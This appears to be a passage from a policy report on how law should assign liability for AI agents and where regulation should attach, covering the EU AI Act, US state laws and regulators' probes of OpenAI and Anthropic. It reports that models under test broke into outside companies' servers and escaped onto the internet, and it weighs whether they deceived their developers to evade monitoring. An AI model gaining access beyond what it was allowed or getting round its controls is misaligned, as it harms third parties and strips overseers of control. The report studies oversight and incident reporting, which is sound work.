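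An American politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must prove that it knew a story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule exists so that people aren't afraid to discuss public affairs. A program has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. They compare a false statement by a chatbot to an injury from a badly designed product. On copyright, they would protect a company from liability if it has taken adequate steps to reduce copying across its whole system.

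The proposal removes the need to prove what software "knew", as O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to do with offences that require no state of mind. It has a weakness in the defamation example, because the company that runs a program fears lawsuits even though the program doesn't, and might block accurate answers about politicians as well as false ones. An objective standard also doesn't by itself determine which of the people behind the program should pay.

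### Ten times too much coffee

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to restock coffee. The shop normally buys 200 bags at $10 each. The agent orders 2,000 from a supplier it found online, pays $20,000 by bank transfer and reports that the job is done. The supplier is a fraud, and the coffee never arrives.

The fraudster owes the money back however the law classifies the AI agent. But the fraudster has vanished, so someone else bears the loss.

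| If the law treats the agent as | Who bears the loss | What that encourages |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The shop | Owners set spending limits and check orders; the developer has less reason to improve the agent |
| A product | The developer, if the agent was defective and the law covers lost money | Developers build in limits and supplier checks, and may charge more; owners may check less |
| A legal agent | The shop, unless the developer counts as the agent and was careless | Owners give clear instructions; honest suppliers query strange orders |
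| A person | The agent, up to whatever money it has; the shop bears the rest | Companies give their agents as little money as possible |

The first row is close to present law. Nearly every US state has a statute under which software can make a contract even if no human reviewed it, so the owner can't cancel an ordinary purchase just because a program made it. This gives the owner a good reason to cap the agent's spending. But the owner can't inspect the model, and may not know that it treats a convincing website as a reliable supplier.

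Treating the agent as a product puts the cost on the developer, which is where Herbosch usually wants it. Suppose checking suppliers against a register of companies would cost the developer $1 a year for each customer, and that without the check one shop in 5,000 loses $20,000 this way each year. The expected loss is $20,000 ÷ 5,000 = $4 per shop, which is more than the check costs, so a developer that leaves it out is careless by Hand's formula. At $10 a year, the check would cost more than it saved, and leaving it out would be reasonable.

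The debate about AI tends to neglect that American courts generally reserve product liability for injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. A shop that has lost only money must usually rely on its contract with the developer, which may cap the developer's liability at a few months' fees. Many mistakes by AI purchasing agents will cost people only money. In those cases, calling the agent a "product" may not help the customer much, even if the label is accurate, unless legislators or courts change the rule.

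Agency law starts from what the agent was told to do. A human buyer who ordered ten times the usual quantity would probably have exceeded their authority, and might owe the shop compensation for carelessness. Software has no money to pay compensation, but its developer does, so the shop would do better if a court treated the developer as the shop's agent, as Lin treated Workday. The developer would then have a reason to make the software ask the owner before placing an unusual order, which would ease the principal-agent problem. An honest supplier, however, could insist that the shop pay for the coffee if the order looked normal for a shop of that size.

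An objective standard of the kind Ayres and Balkin favour would help a court divide the loss. A careful buyer would have noticed both the quantity and the unknown supplier. The owner could have set a limit based on past orders, which would have reduced the loss to $2,000, but only the developer could have built in a supplier check, which would have prevented all of it. A judge who could divide the loss by fault might therefore put most of it on the developer and leave some with the owner. That seems fairer than any single row of the table, and it gives both a reason to be careful.

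### Legal personhood

The option in the last row of the table has had official support. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider measures for harm by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected to this status in an open letter the following year, and the Commission didn't propose it. In October 2020, the Parliament itself called for clarification that AI systems have no legal personality.

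A legal person doesn't need a mind. Companies are legal persons, and maritime law even lets a creditor sue a ship. The court can seize the ship and sell it, which works because a ship is valuable and hard to hide. A copy of a program is neither, so seizing it wouldn't help the victim. If the coffee-buying agent were a legal person with $5,000 in its account, the shop would recover $5,000 and lose $15,000. The developer could start another copy the next morning, leaving the first agent as the scapegoat Bryson warned about. A legislature could require each agent to carry enough insurance to pay its victims, but it could impose the same requirement on the developer or the shop without creating a new legal person.

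*Tool or Colleague*, an essay against AI personhood, describes newer arguments for it, including the suggestion that language models may be developing "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others are thinking. But having that ability wouldn't mean a model could pay for damage it caused.

Several US states have denied AI legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids the state's public bodies to recognise AI, lakes, plants or the weather as legal persons. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) describes Ohio's House Bill 469 as the most notable attempt to rule out AI personhood. The bill would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood" and declare that they have no consciousness or self-awareness.

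A legislature can decide who counts as a person in its courts, but it can't settle by vote whether a machine is conscious. The Ohio bill tries to do both, though its ban on AI personhood works whether or not machines are conscious. The ban prevents a company from leaving its victims to collect from a program, but it doesn't specify how a judge should divide the $20,000 between the shop and the developer.

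## Where regulation attaches: to uses, models, developers or agents

Regulation has to work before anyone suffers a loss, whereas a judge can divide a loss only afterwards. Legislators must therefore decide in advance what triggers a rule. The trigger can be a use of AI, a kind of model, a kind of company, or the behaviour of a program while it runs.

People's views of what AI is affect what they think the law should regulate. If AI is a tool, the job someone gives it matters most, so rules about uses fit well. If some systems take steps that nobody chose, it makes more sense to regulate whoever trains the system, or the system itself while it runs. The match is loose, because people who compare AI to a pill rather than a hammer also want rules for its makers, and most AI laws combine two or more kinds of rule.

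### Rules for uses

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, sorts AI systems into four risk levels. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, judging loan applications and screening CVs, remain legal but carry extra duties. The Commission's reason is that people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether the rejection was unfair.

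Under this approach, the duties attached to a model depend on its use and can range from heavy to almost none. An employer that uses a model to rank job applicants will have to meet the high-risk rules, while a florist who uses the same model to write greeting cards will not. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the high-risk rules have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as CV sorters, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The delay allows time to write technical standards that tell companies how to comply. Until the rules take effect, rejected applicants in Europe have to rely on older law.

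Rules for uses can also reach much further than their drafters intended. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in early 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI made a decision with a material effect on someone's access to jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the bill counted small intermediate choices as decisions. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because it determines who sees the advert.

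A tighter definition would fix that. Their other, more fundamental objection is that a duty on users can fall on people who can do nothing about the problem. If training leaves a model with a tendency to deceive people, its users can't detect or remove that tendency, and they may be the ones deceived.

The dispute over what AI rules should apply to became prominent in 2024 with California's SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations and over $100 million of computing power. It would have required their developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

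Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message he objected that the bill applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting or for an important decision, so a large model would face strict standards even for trivial tasks. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection about settings follows from the tool view. In warning about small models, however, he accepted that a model can be dangerous in itself and disputed only whether size is a good way to identify the dangerous ones.

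Newsom's point about size has held up better than his point about trivial tasks, which is weaker than it sounds. A model that can help someone make a weapon keeps that ability even if most people use it for recipes, and the developer can test for it once, before release.

### Rules for models

The European Union added a chapter to the AI Act that regulates general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every company that provides such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Article 55 of the Act (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*) requires them to test the model by trying to make it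 misbehave. The article covers risks from developing the model as well as from selling or using it.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10^25 operations. A company can argue that its model doesn't pose such risk, and the Commission can change the criteria as technology advances, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

Training compute, the total number of operations, appealed to regulators for practical reasons. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a Georgetown University research centre, observes that it is fairly easy to define and measure, that it tracks what a model can do, and that a high threshold automatically spares small developers, who can't afford such training. Engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

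training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it is trained on. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold. A model four times as large, trained on the same data, takes about 2.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but a quarter of SB 1047's.

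The formula leaves out everything that happens after training, which has become a serious omission. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, reasoned at length before answering, and its answers improved when it had more computing time for each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming, although SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Caputo (2025) explains that while progress depended on ever larger training runs, regulators could watch who was buying the chips and predict roughly how capable the next model would be, but that both methods work less well if the improvement comes from somewhere else.

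Even counting the operations used to train a model is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include operations used to generate artificial training data, or those from a run that crashed and had to restart. It is also unclear whether a model trained below the threshold should be exempt if it uses a more efficient design discovered by the developer's covered model. Companies have a reason to choose whichever answers keep them below the threshold. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold also gradually covers ordinary models that no longer worry anyone.

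Regulators can change the threshold, but the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, fears that legal definitions of frontier models will diverge, because the European Commission can amend its figure while California's newer law requires only an annual reassessment. It wants Congress to have a federal centre develop one definition based on capabilities.

If legal duties applied only once a dangerous capability was found, developers would have a reason not to look for one. This is a strong argument for keeping a crude threshold, even though a rule based on capabilities would seem more sensible than one based on training compute. Regulators can still use compute to decide which companies have to test their models, as long as nobody takes a low figure as evidence that a model is safe.

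### Rules for developers

A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which focuses more on the company. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Whether the rules apply depends on both the model and the company. A developer is covered if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply only if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million.

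New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same $500 million revenue test. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

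Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base coverage only on a company's characteristics. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. They expect this figure to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models. They also expect legislators with no technical training to be able to understand it.

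Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that frontier AI resembles banking more than it resembles drugs. A drug company can't usually make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so regulators approve each drug. A bank can turn a safe account into a risky one overnight by mismanaging its other business, so regulators supervise the bank. Similarly, an AI developer might let a rival steal a method for training powerful models, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish its own safety committee. A rule about the properties of models would miss all of these. It could also miss a dangerous combination of models. One model might be a skilled agent that doesn't know how to make biological weapons, and another might have that knowledge but little skill. Each could pass its own test, and the company could still connect them.

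The comparison supports rules for companies more than it supports a spending threshold. A company that finds a cheap way to train powerful models might spend $300 million a year and fall below the threshold. So might someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A revenue test would miss a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing. Legislators could close some of these gaps by covering any company that meets either a spending test or a compute test, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach allows.

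### Rules for running agents

None of these rules specifies what a program may do unsupervised with a company credit card. Rules on how agents operate would, and most proposals for such rules combine four measures.

An identifier shows who is responsible for an agent. Whoever runs the agent would register it and receive a digital key. The agent's software would sign its requests with the key, and a website could check the signature against the register to find out whom to contact if the agent caused trouble. Shops might want such a system. Amazon sued Perplexity partly because Perplexity refused to label its shopping assistant's traffic. Criminals wouldn't register their agents, so a website would have to decide whether to serve unregistered visitors, and strict checks could make it harder for people to browse anonymously.

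An activity log records an agent's prompts, its actions and any approvals. OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in July, more than anyone could read as they appeared, but an investigator can search them afterwards if the agents can't edit the record. Permission limits control which accounts, files and websites an agent can reach, and human checkpoints make it wait for a person's approval.

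Limits on size and number work best together, since

largest loss between checks = actions allowed × largest loss per action

An agent limited to $200 per purchase can still lose $10,000 if it can make 50 purchases before anyone checks, and it can empty the account if nobody has limited the number of purchases.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, recommends most of this. It advises companies to restrict an agent's autonomy and access to tools and data from the start, to decide which steps need a person's approval, to test agents before and after release, and to tell users what the agents can do. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper that month on how organisations could identify agents and control what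 they access. Neither Singapore's framework nor NIST's guidance is binding, but companies can come under pressure to follow such standards if insurers require them or a court uses them to decide what a careful company would have done.

These measures suit the agent view best, but supporters of the tool view such as Newport also want strong constraints on agents.

### Three cases under four kinds of rule

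Three cases show the differences. In the first, an employer's AI system unfairly rejects older applicants. In the second, a user asks a model to help plan a crime. In the third, a model breaks into another company's computers during an internal test, before it has any users, as happened in July.

| Kind of rule | Biased hiring tool | User seeks help with a crime | Damage during internal testing |
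|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Fits well; hiring is on the EU's high-risk list | Criminal law punishes the user; the high-risk list adds little | Misses it; there is no user and no listed use |
| Models | Helps little; the tool may not use a general-purpose model | Developer must test for the gravest dangers and reduce them | Depends on whether duties start before release |
| Developers | Misses most sellers of hiring software | Company must plan for catastrophic misuse, not ordinary crime | Covers the company's internal risks, but it may not have to report the event |
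| Running agents | Log helps to reveal the bias; a person can review rejections | Limits what an agent can do, but not what a chatbot can explain | Fits well, if the rule applies inside the developer's own offices |

A country that adopted only one of these approaches would leave a serious gap, because California's SB 53 would not help the rejected applicant and the EU's hiring rules would do nothing for Hugging Face.

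Rules for uses don't cover the internal test because they apply only when somebody uses a system for a listed purpose, and usually only when that use affects somebody else. An employer who uses a system to decide whether to hire an applicant meets both conditions. In July, OpenAI had no customer for the unreleased model, and its only purpose was to find out what the models could do. Legislators could add "testing dangerous models" to a list of high-risk uses, but this would in effect be a rule for developers, since only they do such testing.

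Rules for developers were little better at getting the July break-in reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a "critical safety incident" shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the break-in caused no such harm.

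An incident falls into the fourth category only if the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and the event shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the July models may have met the test condition, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking on set tasks and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. They are less sure about deception, since the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The catastrophe condition is the hardest to meet because a break-in that injured nobody is far less serious than mass death, although almost any improvement in a model's abilities could count.

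The statute's deception condition raises the dispute over whether AI is a tool or an agent. If deception requires an intention to mislead, a company can avoid reporting by plausibly arguing that software has no intentions. The people who need the report usually can't prove otherwise without the information it would contain. A rule could instead require a report whenever a model gains access that its developer tried to deny it, which an engineer could check from the records.

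### Whether the EU's research exemption covers the tests

In Europe, the dispute is about whether the AI Act applied to the July test. Three passages in the Act suggest that it didn't. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company has developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development."

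The Chinese business site Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) sees a structural flaw in the rules, because the drafters had finished products in mind and the break-in came from a model still in the laboratory. It adds that a person who did what the models did would have committed a series of crimes. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own account, in which an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed part in the break-in.

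The case for coverage takes more steps. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, works through them:

1. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. It doesn't have to sell anything.
2. Companies that use a model internally usually build it into a larger system, with software that lets it act.
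3. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, says that a model counts as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
4. So a model that a company's own staff use can fall under the Act before any customer sees it.

The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Frontier models are the most likely to have that status.

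Pistillo also reads the scientific exemption narrowly. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, and a company that uses a model to build its next commercial model is arguably doing the latter. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's law on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research means work in small quantities under controlled conditions, with measures to limit people's exposure. If a court accepted the comparison, a test with 1,200 agents that escaped onto the internet would be hard to describe as controlled.

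This argument is convincing for models that staff already use in their work, but weaker for a model that a company has only tested. Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use arguably falls outside the Act, so whether the Act covers the July model depends partly on whether OpenAI's staff had already been using it, and on whether they, or anyone relying on its output, were in the EU. Even if the model had only been tested, the Act might still apply, because Article 2(8), as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had intended an isolated test, but the models got into a real company's servers. A lawyer could argue that this made it a real-world test, or that an accident can't change what kind of test a company was running.

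The Commission may not need to win that argument. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development, and the July test also used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI did intend for customers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the July incident but may not require companies to report future ones. A clearer law would start the duties when a developer first lets a powerful model act, whatever the developer plans to do with it later. Illinois has gone some way towards this. According to Huxiu, its law names development as a trigger, but the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, and the law covers earlier work mostly through assessments of internal use and yearly audits.

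### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. By the end of the month, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed the first formal requests for information. Huxiu reports more than thirty recipients.

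OpenAI and Anthropic attracted particular attention, OpenAI because of the July break-in and Anthropic because it had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both had already given documents to the EU's AI Office voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

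Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still reading the answers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would avoid much of the dispute over the exemption. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

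American officials are using a much older law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices.

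The FTC's power has no research exemption or compute threshold, so the agency can skip the questions that occupy lawyers in Brussels. But consumer law protects consumers, and Hugging Face wasn't one of OpenAI's customers in the test. The FTC would probably have an easier case if a company had overstated its safeguards to the public. Such a case would punish the misleading promise, so a company that had promised nothing about its tests would face less legal risk.

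### What both views can support, and what divides them

Incident reports are the easiest measure for both sides to support, because they can cover product failures, which concern people who see AI as a tool, and steps nobody chose, which concern people who see it as an agent. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in hacking or biology, or that expose a security failure. To limit the burden of reporting, they would accept periodic reports for most events, and a brief notice first when a full report would distract engineers still containing the damage. They also want the reports to reach people who can act on them, and find it odd that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal use of AI.

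An inspector can also check for limits on unsupervised operation, logs that agents can't alter, secure test environments and independent audits without a theory of mind. Even some opponents of heavy regulation have moved in this direction. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the dangers of frontier models "very much real" and says government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them. It points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American securities firms regulate themselves under government supervision. A Lawfare article describes a possible AI version, whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The article acknowledges that the industry might capture such a body, and proposes to prevent this through the body's internal rules and the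 supervising agency.

Identifiers for AI agents could support treating them as tools or as legal parties, depending on what the register records. A register that links each agent to a company or person works like a number plate, which identifies a car without making it responsible for a crash. Listing the agent as a party that can make contracts and owe money in its own name would be a step towards the legal personhood that Bryson and others reject.

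The two sides also disagree about whether the law should place duties on the software itself. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to address AI agents directly, while a supporter of the tool view would put the same requirement on the developer. A company building an agent that refuses illegal orders might do the same engineering either way. But if the agent broke the law anyway, a developer under the first approach could point to the agent's duty and argue that its own was only to take reasonable care.

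Rules for research inside AI companies are more divisive, since they restrict work that has not yet produced anything for sale. People who take the agent view have reason to want them, because a system that acts can do damage before it is sold. Those who take the tool view might object that nobody regulates a hammer while it is being designed. But governments do regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs and factories that make explosives, where the work itself can hurt people nearby. A supporter of the tool view who accepts those rules has no principled reason to exempt a company whose system can break into someone else's servers during a test, though they might reasonably want the rule to cover only tests that carry such a risk.
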